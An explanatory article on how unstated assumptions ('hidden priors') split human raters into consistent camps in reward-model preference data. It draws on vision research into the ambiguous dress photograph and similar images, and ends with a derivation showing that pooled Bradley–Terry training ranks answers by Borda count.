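# Hidden priors behind systematic disagreement between raters in preference data

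## Raters who disagree because they assume different things

Preference data record which of two or more answers to the same prompt a person preferred. Developers of AI systems use them to train a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score, and then use the scores to train the AI system itself. The people who compare the answers, called raters, often disagree. Carelessness explains some of this disagreement, and differences in taste explain more. A less obvious cause is that the prompt leaves out a fact that matters, and raters make different assumptions about it without noticing.

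A rater's hidden prior is the set of probabilities the rater assigns to facts the item leaves unstated. If many raters share one hidden prior and many others share another, they form camps, which are groups that each judge a whole family of items alike but differently from other raters. The best-known case comes from vision, where people saw different colours in the same photograph of a dress because they assumed different lighting.

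The running example is a prompt that asks for a farewell speech for a colleague. Raters compare a formal speech with a teasing one, and nothing in the prompt indicates whether the event is a banquet or drinks in a bar.

### From comparisons to a reward model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes how developers usually collect preference data. A rater sees a prompt with two answers and marks a preference, most often on a five-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", with a tie in the middle. Some early projects used an eight-point scale, which rules out ties, and reduced each rating to a choice between A and B before training. Many developers agree on written instructions with a vendor and then buy the judgments from it. A small contract costs around $500,000, and a typical one delivers weekly batches over about six weeks. AI judges now supply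 part of the data. Their judgments work about as well as human ones in academic comparisons, but the leading labs still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

Public preference datasets rarely show disagreement between raters. According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), the major ones either have one rater per item or merge several raters' choices into a single consensus label.

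To build the reward model, developers take a language model and attach a small extra layer that turns its internal representation of a prompt and answer into one number, R. They then fit these numbers with the Bradley–Terry model, the standard rule linking scores to choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(R(A) − R(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The logistic function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. If the two scores are equal, the rule gives each answer a 50% chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, a gap of 2 gives it 88%, and a gap of 4 gives it 98%. Adding ten to every score changes none of these chances, because they depend only on the gap. Training adjusts the scores to minimize the average of −log σ(R(chosen) − R(rejected)). At a gap of 2, this penalty is 0.13 if the rater chose the higher-scoring answer and 2.13 if the rater chose the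 other, so the choices that the current scores make unlikely have the most influence on training.

The formula gives each answer one score and has no term for the rater. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call anything else that affects a choice "hidden context". When raters split evenly between two answers, the formula treats the answers as equally good, whatever the reason for the split.

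### Five sources of disagreement

Raters often disagree. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, put typical agreement between two raters at about 65%, compared with 50% by chance. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined individual judgments in two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Leaving aside pairs on which no rater had more than a slight preference, they found that raters favored opposite responses in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. They then sorted samples of these disagreements by cause, by hand, allowing more than one cause per pair. It helps to distinguish five kinds of cause, because each calls for a different response.

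**Random slips.** A tired rater means to choose the formal speech but clicks on the other. Such slips show up when the same person judges the same thing twice. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examined data in which one rater scored the same exchange, "Hello" answered by an offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten raters repeated 75 comparisons after three days and picked the same side 68% of the time. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) cites a study of four language tasks in which raters were inconsistent about 25% of the time. These figures probably overstate how often raters slip, since a person can also change their mind for a reason. Another rater discussed in *Position* scored the same neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model at both 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one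 day and evasive on the other.

A rater can misread the instructions, for example by picking the speech with the better prose when asked which one the guests would enjoy more. Vague wording can also lead careful raters to judge by different criteria. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Each rater can be consistent from one week to the next, so repeating the question won't reveal the problem.

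**Raters can have different values or tastes.** Two raters may both picture a banquet, but only one likes teasing. Among the items Zhang and colleagues sorted, raters disagreed over two recipes for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky", though none of them lacked information. Even experts disagree this way. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) traces disagreement among mental-health experts to different clinical philosophies.

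**Different knowledge.** The formal speech credits a line to Churchill, and only one rater knows that Churchill never said it. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) give a harder case, in which a rater may not be competent to tell whether an attempted mathematical proof is correct. They also describe an early experiment with a simulated robot hand. People watching the video sometimes believed that the hand had grasped a ball when it was only in front of the ball, and they rewarded the wrong behaviour.

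Raters can disagree because they make different assumptions about what an item leaves unsaid. Expertise doesn't help, because nothing in the item settles which assumption is right. In *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026), raters had to say how two passages of text were connected while seeing only a sentence or two on either side. When the text came from a novel, their labels depended on the wider story each of them imagined. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) describes the same thing in judgments of whether one sentence follows from another. If the second sentence adds a small, plausible detail, some raters take it as implied and stricter ones reject it. In preference data, Zhang and colleagues cite the prompt "Pretend you are a postgresql server". One answer describes the server in the first person and the other imitates its command line, and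 both are fair readings of the prompt.

Zhang and colleagues attribute 20% of the disagreements they sorted in MultiPref, and 22% in HelpSteer2, to underspecified prompts of this sort. These figures may undercount hidden priors. The researchers treat their largest category, verbosity (38% and 44%), as individual taste. But a rater who prefers the short answer may be picturing a reader in a hurry, and one who prefers the technical answer may be picturing an engineer. We can't tell from the choices alone whether a preference reflects taste or an assumption about the reader.

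*Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) also lists five causes but divides them differently: error, ambiguity in the instructions, impossibility (the data do not contain enough to settle the answer), subjectivity, and identity (the raters are the wrong kind, such as an AI system when the task called for human opinion). A hidden prior falls under both impossibility, because the item lacks a fact, and subjectivity, because the rater supplies one. The paper defines subjectivity to include values, beliefs, opinions and assumptions. That is too broad for the present purpose, because adding the missing fact to the prompt should remove a disagreement about assumptions but not one about values.

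Raters can also lose pay when managers mistake one source of disagreement for another. Harvey and colleagues describe annotation managers who treated all low agreement as error, rejected large amounts of work and declined to pay for it. Rejecting the work would not have fixed the data if the tasks were ambiguous or impossible to settle.

### A formal definition

Let s stand for a situation that the item leaves open, such as "the event is formal". Let p_r(s) be the probability that rater r gives to that situation on reading the item, and let u(A, s) be the value of answer A if s is the case. Rater r then prefers A to B with probability

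σ( Σ_s p_r(s) [u(A, s) − u(B, s)] )

The formula weights A's advantage over B in each possible situation by how likely the rater thinks that situation is, adds up the results, and applies the same logistic function as before to the sum. The function p_r is the rater's hidden prior.

Two earlier models have nearly this form. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) model a single rater with fixed values who sees only part of what an AI system did, forms a belief about the rest, and chooses according to the expected value under that belief. Pitis and colleagues average the value of an answer over the intentions a user might have had in writing the prompt. Adding the subscript r allows two raters to read the same words, share the same values and still choose differently.

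The formula can also represent the other sources of disagreement. Slips are covered by σ, which leaves some chance that a rater chooses the answer they value less. If raters had different tastes, u would need a subscript r. If a rater misreads the instruction, the answer to some other question replaces u. Different knowledge and different assumptions both change p_r, and they differ only in whether a better-informed rater could have settled the fact from the item.

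Hidden priors can make raters disagree when the better answer depends on the situation. Which reply to a medical question is better, for instance, may depend on whether the person asking is a doctor. If A is better than B by the same amount in every situation, the probabilities cancel out and all raters behave alike. Pitis and colleagues borrow a distinction from the economist Amartya Sen, who called a value judgment "basic" if it is supposed to hold under all conceivable circumstances and "non-basic" otherwise. They suspect that many, perhaps most, preference comparisons ask for non-basic judgments.

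### The speech example in numbers

Suppose every rater agrees that the formal speech is better by 2 at a formal event and worse by 2 at an informal one. Camp 1 thinks the event is formal with probability 0.9, so its expected advantage for the formal speech is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 2 = 1.6, and it prefers that speech with probability σ(1.6) ≈ 83%. Camp 2 thinks the event is formal with probability 0.2, so its expected advantage is 0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 2 = −1.2, and the probability falls to σ(−1.2) ≈ 23%.

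| What the prompt states about the event | Camp 1 chooses the formal speech | Camp 2 chooses the formal speech | Equal mix of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% | 23% | 53% |
| It is formal | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| It is informal | 12% | 12% | 12% |

The 53% in the first row looks like a near tie, and a Bradley–Terry model fitted to it would put the two speeches 0.13 apart, but neither camp thinks they are close to equal. The figure also depends on the mix of raters hired. With four raters from camp 1 for every one from camp 2, it would be 71%, and the formal speech would look clearly better.

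The threshold between the camps is a 0.5 probability of a formal event only because the stakes are symmetrical. If a formal speech in a bar were worse by 6 instead of 2, a rater would need to be more than 75% sure of a formal event before favouring the formal speech. The results depend little on the assumption that raters average over situations. If each rater instead pictured one kind of event, with the same probabilities, and judged the speeches for that event, camp 1 would choose the formal speech 80% of the time and camp 2 27%, close to the rates under averaging.

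Once the prompt states that the event is formal, p_r is 1 for that situation in both camps and the split disappears. Two raters drawn at random from the equal mix would agree 50% of the time before the change and 79% after it. The effect is much smaller on real prompts. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) added follow-up questions with answers to vague queries such as "Is coffee good for you?", specifying, for example, that the user has hypertension. Agreement between human raters rose by about 3 to 5 percentage points. Either hidden priors account for a modest part of ordinary disagreement, or the added context often left out the fact on which the raters differed; the averages don't show which. The added context still sometimes reversed which of two AI models ranked higher.

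### What a practitioner has to find out

In the table, the camps are known and the choices follow from them. Real preference data contains only the choices, so an analyst has to infer the camps from them, and the order of the steps matters.

1. Is there a split? Raters who all gave "formal" a probability of 0.53 would also produce the 53%, with no camps at all.
2. Is the split stable? If the same people change sides when they see the item again, there may be nothing behind it except slips or passing moods.
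3. Who is in each camp? One comparison says little about a rater, since even in camp 1 about one choice in six goes to the teasing speech. Membership has to come from many items.
4. What does each camp assume? Raters seldom notice that they have assumed anything, and a difference in taste can produce exactly the same 83% and 23%.
5. How should the reward model hold the result? It could keep a separate score for each camp, take the missing fact as an input, or go on using one score in the knowledge of what that score averages over.

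## What ambiguous photographs reveal about hidden priors

Hidden priors are easier to study in photographs with unclear lighting than in preference data. The missing fact is the colour of the light, and researchers can change it or ask people what they assumed about it. Values hardly matter, because everyone is trying to name the colours correctly. In the earlier formula, u is the same for every viewer, so stable disagreement must come from p_r or from differences between people's eyes.

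This research began with a photograph of a striped dress that is blue with black lace. The photograph spread across the internet in February 2015 because some people saw the dress as white with gold lace while others, sometimes looking at the same screen, saw it as blue and black.

### How one photograph can show two sets of colours

A strawberry looks red in sunshine, in shade and under a lamp, although it sends different light to the eye each time. Vision scientists call this ability to see stable colours under changing light colour constancy. In outline, it works like this:

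1. Light falls on a surface, which reflects a certain share of each wavelength.
2. The eye receives the product of the two, and the product alone doesn't reveal how much is due to the light and how much to the surface.
3. The visual system estimates the light, mostly from the rest of the scene.
4. It discounts that light, in effect dividing it out. What remains is the colour the person sees.

A hidden prior can enter at the third step. If the scene doesn't contain enough information to identify the lighting, the viewer's estimate has to come partly from what they expect.

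The color a viewer infers depends heavily on the light they assume is falling on the cloth. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a patch of the photograph sends the eye 40 units of long-wavelength (yellowish) light and 48 units of short-wavelength (bluish) light. If the light on the cloth is dim and bluish, at 50 and 60 units, the cloth must reflect 80% of each, which makes it white. If the light is bright and yellowish, at 100 and 60 units, the cloth must reflect 40% of the long wavelengths and 80% of the short ones, which makes it blue. Likewise, the brownish lace is gold if it is in bluish shade, or black with a warm sheen if it is under a yellow lamp.

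Drissi Daoudi, Doerig and colleagues (2017), in *The role of one-shot learning in #TheDress*, similarly divided the red, green and blue values of every pixel in the photograph itself by an estimate of the light. An estimate from the bright top right corner made the dress darker and closer to blue and black, while one from the dark bottom left made it closer to white and gold.

In most photographs, the surroundings show what kind of light is falling on an object. In the photograph of the dress, which Cecilia Bleasdale took with a phone in an English shop at dusk on a winter afternoon, the cues conflict. Wallisch (2017) points out in *Illumination assumptions account for individual differences in the perceptual interpretation* that the top of the picture suggests daylight and the bottom suggests artificial light. The picture is also overexposed. Toscani, Gegenfurtner and Doerschner (2017),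 in *Differences in illumination estimation in #thedress*, cite measurements showing that the real dress is much darker than it looks in the photograph, and that its lace is black, not brown.

The dress's colours add to the ambiguity. Witzel, Racey and O'Regan (2017), in *The most reasonable explanation of "the dress"*, found that 86% of the variation in these colours runs along a single line from blue to yellow. The background's average colour lies close to this line, which also nearly follows the range of colours of natural daylight. A bluish patch could therefore be blue cloth, or pale cloth in bluish shade. When other researchers rotated the photograph's colours away from this line, everyone saw similar colours, such as a pink dress.

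The layout of the scene also affects what people see. Hesslinger and Carbon (2016), in *#TheDress*, compared 24 people from each camp and found that the two camps differed less when the image was scrambled, which removed much of the information about the lighting.

### What 13,417 people reported

Wallisch tested the lighting explanation with two online surveys. The first, which began in March 2015, had 8,084 respondents, and the second, a year later, had 5,333. In the first survey, 59% remembered first seeing white and gold, 27% blue and black, and 9% blue and gold. The figures in the second were 56%, 31% and 7%.

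Both surveys asked whether the dress was in a shadow. Light in a shadow tends to be bluish, so people who believed the dress was in one should have discounted blue and seen white and gold. Consistent with this, the share who saw white and gold varied with the belief by about 20 percentage points in the first survey and about 40 in the second. But the same people reported their belief and the colours they saw at the same time, so someone who remembered a white dress could have inferred that it was in shadow because it looked rather blue for white cloth.

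Wallisch also looked for a cause in people's daily lives. Early risers ("larks") spend more of their waking hours in daylight, while late risers ("owls") spend more of theirs under traditional bulbs, whose light is less blue. If exposure shapes the lighting people expect, larks should see white and gold more often. Respondents placed themselves in one of four groups from strong owl to strong lark, and in both surveys white and gold became more common towards the lark end. Owls were also more likely to say that the light on the dress was artificial. Few people would adjust their account of when they get up to match the colour of a dress, so backward reasoning is a poor explanation for these results.

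Gender had a small and statistically unreliable effect. The evidence for an effect of age is stronger. The share of people seeing white and gold rose from about 50% in late adolescence to just above 60% in middle age, then fell after 65 to about 30% at 75. Lenses yellow with age, older people grew up with different lighting, and retirement changes how much time people spend in front of screens, so it is hard to tell from the curve which of these is responsible.

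The surveys have other weaknesses. People reported what they remembered seeing, sometimes a year later, and nobody controlled the screens they had seen it on. The effects of shadow and sleeping habits were also noticeably stronger in the second survey. Wallisch suggests that fewer people were clicking through out of curiosity by then, but this is a guess.

### Are there really two groups?

The most serious objection is that respondents had to pick from a short list of colour pairs. As Wallisch concedes, a forced choice can make any smooth range of experiences look like two groups.

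Feitosa-Santana, Lutze and colleagues (2018), in *Assessment of #TheDress With Traditional Color Vision Tests*, avoided the problem by asking 52 young adults to adjust a coloured disc until it matched the dress. For the bright cloth, the matches formed a continuum with two nearly separate clusters, and a clear cutoff colour divided people who said "white" from people who said "blue". For the dark lace, no cutoff in hue divided the groups, but they differed in how light they made their matches. So the camps aren't just a product of the answer options, though they aren't sharply separated.

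The share of people in each camp also varies a good deal between studies. Lafer-Sousa, Hermann and Conway (2015) surveyed 1,401 people and, according to Discover's *'The Dress' Was More Than a Meme*, found nearly the reverse of Wallisch's proportions.

| Study | People | White and gold | Blue and black | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallisch, first survey | 8,084 | 59% | 27% | 14% |
| Wallisch, second survey | 5,333 | 56% | 31% | 13% |
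| Lafer-Sousa and colleagues | 1,401 | about 30% | about 60% | about 10% |
| Feitosa-Santana and colleagues | 52 | 40% | 29% | 31% |
| Witzel and colleagues | 31 | 34% | 25% | about 40% |

Feitosa-Santana and colleagues let people use any colour names they liked, and Witzel and colleagues let them name the cloth and the lace separately from a list of 13 terms. In both studies many more people fell outside the two famous camps, perhaps because the freer formats allowed other answers. But the samples were small and the studies differed in other ways, so any single study is a poor guide to how common each camp is in the population. It is also unclear why people cluster at all instead of spreading evenly along the line. *What colour are your eyes?*, a 2019 lecture, concluded that no theory yet explained it.

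### Building the disagreement on purpose

An explanation devised for a single photograph may fit it by luck. Until 2019, all the images known to divide people this way, including photos of a jacket and a sports shoe, had turned up by accident. In *Disagreeing about Crocs and socks*, Wallisch and Karlovich (2019) set out to make new ones.

The researchers chose an object that could plausibly be any colour, a pair of rubber clogs that Crocs sold in 28 colours. They photographed the clogs against plain black, which gives no clue about the light, and adjusted coloured lamps until the clogs reflected something close to grey. Then they added white tube socks, which took on the colour of the lamps. Viewers who assume such socks are white can infer the colour of the light from them and discount it, while other viewers will accept the greenish socks and greyish clogs as they appear.

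The researchers kept answers from 5,762 people, after removing those who admitted they weren't taking the survey seriously or reported impaired colour vision. Each image appeared on its own page, and nobody could go back to an earlier one. Two images showed pink and mint clogs under normal light, and about 98% of people named the right colour for each. Bad screens and careless clicking therefore can't account for much of the disagreement over the ambiguous images.

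People agreed far less under the coloured lamps. The most divisive image showed pink clogs in green light. The most common answer was green, at 40%, and three other answers each had more than 10%. People who saw the socks as white were more than 12 times as likely to see the clogs as pink. Those who did not were over four times as likely to see green clogs and over twice as likely to see grey ones.

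People were consistent from one image to the next. In another photograph of the pink clogs, 18% of all respondents saw pink, compared with 86% of those who had seen pink in the most divisive image. The pattern extended to the sports shoe, which some people see as pink and white and others as grey and green. Almost 90% of those who saw pink clogs saw a pink shoe, against just over 10% of those who saw green clogs. But how someone saw the clogs predicted little or nothing about how they saw the dress.

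Even a factor of 12 doesn't prove that an assumption about socks caused the pink percept. Anyone who discounts the green light, for whatever reason, will see both white socks and pink clogs, so both answers may result from the same estimate. Wallisch and Karlovich had some evidence from outside the image. People who wore white tube socks were more likely to see the socks as white and the clogs as pink, though the researchers thought the effect was too weak to claim they understood it. Familiarity with Crocs made no difference, which is reasonable because Crocs come in 28 colours, and people who know the brand still can't infer the colour of a particular pair. The researchers proposed, but did not run, a stronger test that would remove the clue by showing the same clogs with socks that stay perfectly white.

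The result did not carry over to the dress, perhaps because an expectation about socks is irrelevant to a dress, or because the clogs vary between pink and green and the dress between blue and yellow. Either way, this is evidence against a quirk of colour vision that affects every image.

Assumptions can be hard to notice. About half of the respondents thought the clogs were in sunlight or ordinary indoor light. Respondents who accepted that some of their beliefs might be wrong were more likely to identify the colour the clogs have in normal light. The question they answered was about beliefs in general, so it only roughly measures how readily someone doubts their own eyes.

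### Lasting priors or assumptions about one scene

When Lafer-Sousa and colleagues first described the dress in 2015, they left two explanations open. People may have learned different expectations about light from the light they live in, or they may share the same expectations and differ in how they read other features of this particular scene. The difference matters for grouping raters. A lasting prior should affect a rater's judgments of many items, and the rater's background may help to predict it. An assumption specific to one kind of item might help predict how a rater reads farewell speeches but not how they read medical questions.

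Witzel and colleagues argued for the second explanation. They asked 31 people in a dark booth to adjust a disc on a screen to match the dress, and later to match the light they thought was falling on it. People who chose a bluer light tended to see the dress as more white and gold (r = −0.39). The same people also adjusted a disc on a black background until it looked neutral grey. This setting, called the generic grey point, should reflect a person's general expectation about light, but it did not predict the colours they saw in the dress (r = −0.02).

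Dropping the outliers strengthens the first correlation to −0.72. Witzel and colleagues prefer this figure because some people seemed to match the light in the background by mistake, but it depends on a decision about whose answers to trust. The near-zero result comes from 31 people, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.37 to 0.34, so the study could have missed a moderate relationship.

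Toscani and colleagues found something similar by a different method. They placed a virtual ball in the photograph and asked people to adjust it until it looked like a white ball in that scene. People who saw a white dress set a bluer light than other people did when the ball was near the dress, but not when it was in the background. Someone who expected bluish light everywhere should have set a bluer light in both places.

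Feitosa-Santana and colleagues found conflicting evidence. Before showing people the dress, they had them adjust a small disc on a dark background until it looked pure white. Those who later saw white and gold had made the disc significantly bluer. Witzel and colleagues had found that much the same kind of general measure predicted nothing. One study had 52 people and the other had 31, so it is hard to say which result is due to chance.

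A failed replication slightly weakens the case for a prior learned from daylight. Feitosa-Santana and colleagues found no relationship between participants' answers to a standard questionnaire about morning and evening habits and the colours they saw (p = 0.898). But only 46 people returned the questionnaire, and their average age was 22, when sleeping habits have not yet settled, so the study could easily have missed an effect that is visible among thousands of people of all ages.

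In the doctoral thesis *Using an illumination discrimination paradigm to investigate the role of illumination priors*, Aston (2017) compared the colours people matched to the dress with the colours they matched to the light, their ability to tell different lights apart, and their sleeping habits. Aston concluded that priors about light "may play a role". In other experiments, which didn't use the dress, Aston found support both for expectations that individuals learn and for a bias towards blue daylight that humans may share.

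Wallisch cites a twin study that attributed about a third of the variation to genes and the rest to environment. This doesn't decide between the explanations either. Genes strongly influence whether a person is a lark or an owl, so they could act by changing how much daylight someone sees, but they could also act on the eye. In *Blue-Black or White-Gold?*, Rabin, Houser and colleagues (2016) found that people with denser yellow pigment at the centre of the retina were more likely to see white and gold, though Wallisch considers the effect too modest to explain the whole split.

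### Changing what people see

To show that an assumption produces a percept, researchers have to change the assumption, not just measure correlations. Earlier demonstrations put the dress in strongly blue or yellow surroundings, but simple contrast between neighbouring colours could have produced the same shift in perceived colour.

Witzel and colleagues therefore made two new pictures in which contrast and lighting worked against each other. In one, a woman wearing the dress stood in shadow with a sunset behind her. In the other, she stood in bright sun in front of a dark cave. Nine people saw the shadow picture and 11 saw the sunny one, and then all 20 looked at the original photograph. Those who had seen the shadow picture tended to see it as white and gold, and those who had seen the sunny picture tended to see it as blue and black. The correlation between the picture people saw first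 and the colours they reported was 0.52 (p < 0.01), and it was 0.56 after the researchers controlled for whether people already knew the photograph. They warn that with groups this small, one group might have contained more white-and-gold viewers from the start.

Drissi Daoudi and colleagues produced a larger effect by controlling what people saw first. They worked in the country of Georgia, where they could still find people who had never seen the dress. They covered the background and most of the dress, leaving one strip visible. With black covers, 82% of participants saw white and gold, and with white covers, 86% saw blue and black. When the researchers removed the covers, most people kept seeing the same colours. The team described this as one-shot learning, in which a single exposure fixes the interpretation.

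The same laboratory repeated the experiment with the sports shoe in *How stable is perception in #TheDress and #TheShoe?* (Drissi-Daoudi, Doerig and colleagues, 2020). 80 people saw a strip of the shoe between coloured covers. When the covers were green, 72% saw pink, compared with 26% of a separate group who saw the whole photograph. Removing the covers changed the answers of only about 18% of people. Red covers had no effect, although they should have pushed people towards grey and turquoise if people were discounting a red light. The covers may have worked partly through contrast rather than an assumption about light. Some people may also have repeated their first answer to seem consistent.

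These experiments suggest that people can form an assumption partly by chance at first sight and then keep it, which falls between applying a lifelong prior and reading the scene afresh. If something similar happens to raters, the first farewell speech they see could determine whether they picture a bar or a banquet for the rest of the batch.

### How fixed the percepts are

Researchers also disagree about how often people switch. In a 2017 study by Rosa Lafer-Sousa and Bevil Conway, about half the viewers said the dress had changed colour for them at least once, and about 12% said it changed frequently. They concluded that the photograph is bistable, like a drawing of a cube that seems to flip between two orientations, though the dress changes much more slowly.

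Drissi-Daoudi and colleagues had 37 people look at photographs of the dress and the shoe once a day for 14 days. Two people (5.4%) saw the dress change colour and three (8.1%) saw the shoe change colour. In each case, the other colours appeared for a few seconds while the person was looking, and then the usual ones came back. One person also sometimes saw different colours in the shoe from one day to the next.

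The two results conflict less than the headline figures suggest, because the first covers everything a person remembers since 2015 and the second covers two weeks. A person's perception can be very stable from day to day and still change once in several years. In other surveys, between 16% and 35% of people reported ever seeing a switch.

People kept their percepts whether they had formed them naturally or because a researcher had covered part of the picture. Finding the same answer two weeks later therefore shows that a split isn't random, but not that the underlying assumption is old or general.

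More recent work suggests that percepts drift over longer periods, even if people rarely switch from one day to the next. *Long-term semantic knowledge predicts changes in color perception* (Green, Conway and Lafer-Sousa, 2024) compares a 2015 survey of 264 people with a repeat of it in 2023 with 688 people. Among respondents who already knew the photograph, reports of blue and black became substantially more common, and reports of white and gold became less common. The researchers think this is because the true colours of the dress had become common knowledge. The surveys had different participants, so they can't show that any one person changed, and some people may have reported the colours they knew to be right.

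Since 2020, researchers have also considered more images and explanations. In *Exploring the Determinants of Color Perception Using #Thedress and Its Variants*, Aston, Denisova and colleagues (2020) reported that people also disagree about the real dress under real lights, so the disagreement doesn't depend on a poor photograph. *Individual Differences in Colour Perception* examined several ambiguous photographs and put more weight on their pale, complementary colours. This account and the one based on lighting may both be right, because an image may need such properties before people's assumptions can make a difference.

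On balance, there is good evidence that people see the dress in different colours because they assume different light on it. The evidence that they carry these assumptions from one scene to another is mixed. It is strongest for the clogs and the shoe, which closely resemble each other.

### Four tests for a hidden prior

Researchers could, in principle, adapt four tests from the vision experiments to study raters. None is enough alone, because each leaves a different rival explanation possible.

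People who saw pink clogs in one photograph usually saw them in the next. Similarly, a rater who pictures a farewell in a bar should prefer the casual invitation and the jokey card, as long as those prompts also leave the setting open. Consistency across related items helps rule out slips, but it can't distinguish an assumption from a taste, because a rater who simply enjoys jokes would show the same pattern.

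Raters' experience should predict which side they take, but only if it bears on the missing fact. Wearing tube socks slightly predicted the colour people saw in the clogs, while knowing about Crocs did not predict it at all. For the speeches, it would be useful to ask raters where their own colleagues hold farewells. Age or country might also predict which side they take, but so many other things vary with both that the result would be hard to interpret, as with the age curve for the dress. Even a good question leaves some doubt, since people who go to farewells in bars may have come to like teasing there.

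**Change when the assumption changes** is the most informative of the four because it can separate an assumption from a taste, but the added fact must be decisive. Suppose the prompt adds a clue that is three times as likely at an informal event as at a formal one. By Bayes' rule, camp 1's probability that the event is formal falls from 0.9 to 0.75, and camp 2's falls from 0.2 to about 0.08. Camp 1's chance of choosing the formal speech then falls from 83% to 73%, and camp 2's from 23% to 16%. Both camps move as predicted, but the gap between them barely narrows, so someone who looked only at the gap would wrongly conclude that the raters differ in taste. A plain statement that the event is informal would close the gap.

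The vision studies also show that people tend to keep their first interpretation. So it would be safer to give the clarified prompt to raters who haven't seen the vague one, after using other items to place them in camps.

A hidden prior should have no effect on comparisons where it is irrelevant. How people saw the socks predicted how they saw the clogs and the shoe but not the dress, and nearly everyone agreed about the clogs in normal light. Without comparisons like these, an analyst could mistake a general habit, such as favouring short answers, for an assumption about the event. For the speeches, a suitable control is two copies of the same text, one with the colleague's name wrong. That mistake is about as bad in a bar as at a banquet, so the camps should agree on which copy is better. If they still disagree, something other than the assumed setting divides them.

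## What a single reward model learns from divided raters

Developers usually pool all the raters' choices and fit one score to each answer, without checking whether the raters fall into groups that consistently disagree. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes the assumption behind this practice, which is that aggregating raters' answers recovers the true signal when they disagree. That is reasonable if the disagreement comes from random errors, which cancel out. Lasting differences between groups remain, and pooling resolves them by what amounts to a voting rule.

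### What raters split over

Each pair of answers in MultiPref has four raters, and each pair in HelpSteer2 has three to five. Zhang and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, and found 0.27 and 0.39. Their full list of causes has ten categories in four classes:

| Class | Category | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
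| Style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Limits of the AI's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False or broken answers | 14% | 24% |

Raters can disagree on a pair for several reasons, and the share attributed to each is approximate. When three of the researchers independently classified 50 more pairs from each dataset, the kappa for their agreement was just under 0.6. Some of the disagreements over style may also come from hidden priors about the reader.

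*Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) examined how ratings were distributed in HelpSteer2, where raters score helpfulness from 1 to 5. In 43% of examples the highest and lowest ratings were at least two points apart, and in 28% the ratings fell into separate clusters. Raters divided into camps would produce this pattern, but with so few raters per example, a cluster may be one person.

The choice of raters also matters. Half of MultiPref's raters are crowd workers and half are screened experts. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) examined the 2,885 pairs on which both crowd workers agreed and both experts agreed. The two groups preferred different responses on 9.2% of them. Four raters from one evenly divided population would sometimes split this way by chance, so the figure doesn't prove that experts and crowd workers have different preferences as groups.

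### Contested pairs look like agreed ones

To test how such splits affect reward models, Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry models based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open language model. They trained one version on the majority's choice for each pair and another on every rater's choice separately. They then recorded the probability each model gave to the answer it scored higher in pairs that were not in the training data.

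| How raters judged the test pair | MultiPref, majority choices | MultiPref, all choices | HelpSteer2, majority choices | HelpSteer2, all choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody opposed the majority's choice | 0.786 | 0.669 | 0.751 | 0.718 |
| Most called it a tie | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.673 | 0.631 |
| They split | 0.798 | 0.663 | 0.722 | 0.678 |
| They split, with strong preferences on both sides | 0.820 | 0.690 | 0.731 | 0.694 |

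On MultiPref, the model trained on majority choices was as confident about contested pairs as about agreed ones. The model trained on every choice was less confident overall but still barely distinguished the two kinds of pair. On HelpSteer2, confidence was slightly lower for contested pairs. All the models were less confident about ties, so they treated a contested pair more like a clear win than like a tie.

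The researchers also tested whether a small gap between scores predicts that raters will disagree. They measured the chance that a random contested pair has a smaller gap than a random agreed pair. Random guessing would give 0.5, and the Bradley–Terry models reached only 0.44 to 0.49. Reward models that output a spread of scores instead of one number reached 0.55 to 0.65.

A reward model can score two responses far apart even when raters are divided between them, probably because it scores responses to new prompts using features that won elsewhere, such as length or tidy formatting. Those features are still present when a new prompt divides people. An even split in the training data, by contrast, should pull the two scores together.

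### Pooled training counts wins

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved what pooled training does with hidden context when data are unlimited, every pair of answers is equally common and the model is free to give each answer any score. It ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others. The argument runs as follows:

1. Let p(a, c) be the share of all raters' comparisons between answers a and c that a wins. Training sees only these shares, whatever the reasons behind them.
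2. Training adjusts the score R(a) until no small change reduces the penalty. At that point Σ_c σ(R(a) − R(c)) = Σ_c p(a, c), so the number of wins the model predicts for a equals the number a really gets.
3. Count each answer's comparison with itself as half a win on both sides. The left side is then the same function for every answer, and it rises as the answer's score rises.
4. An answer with more wins must therefore have a higher score.

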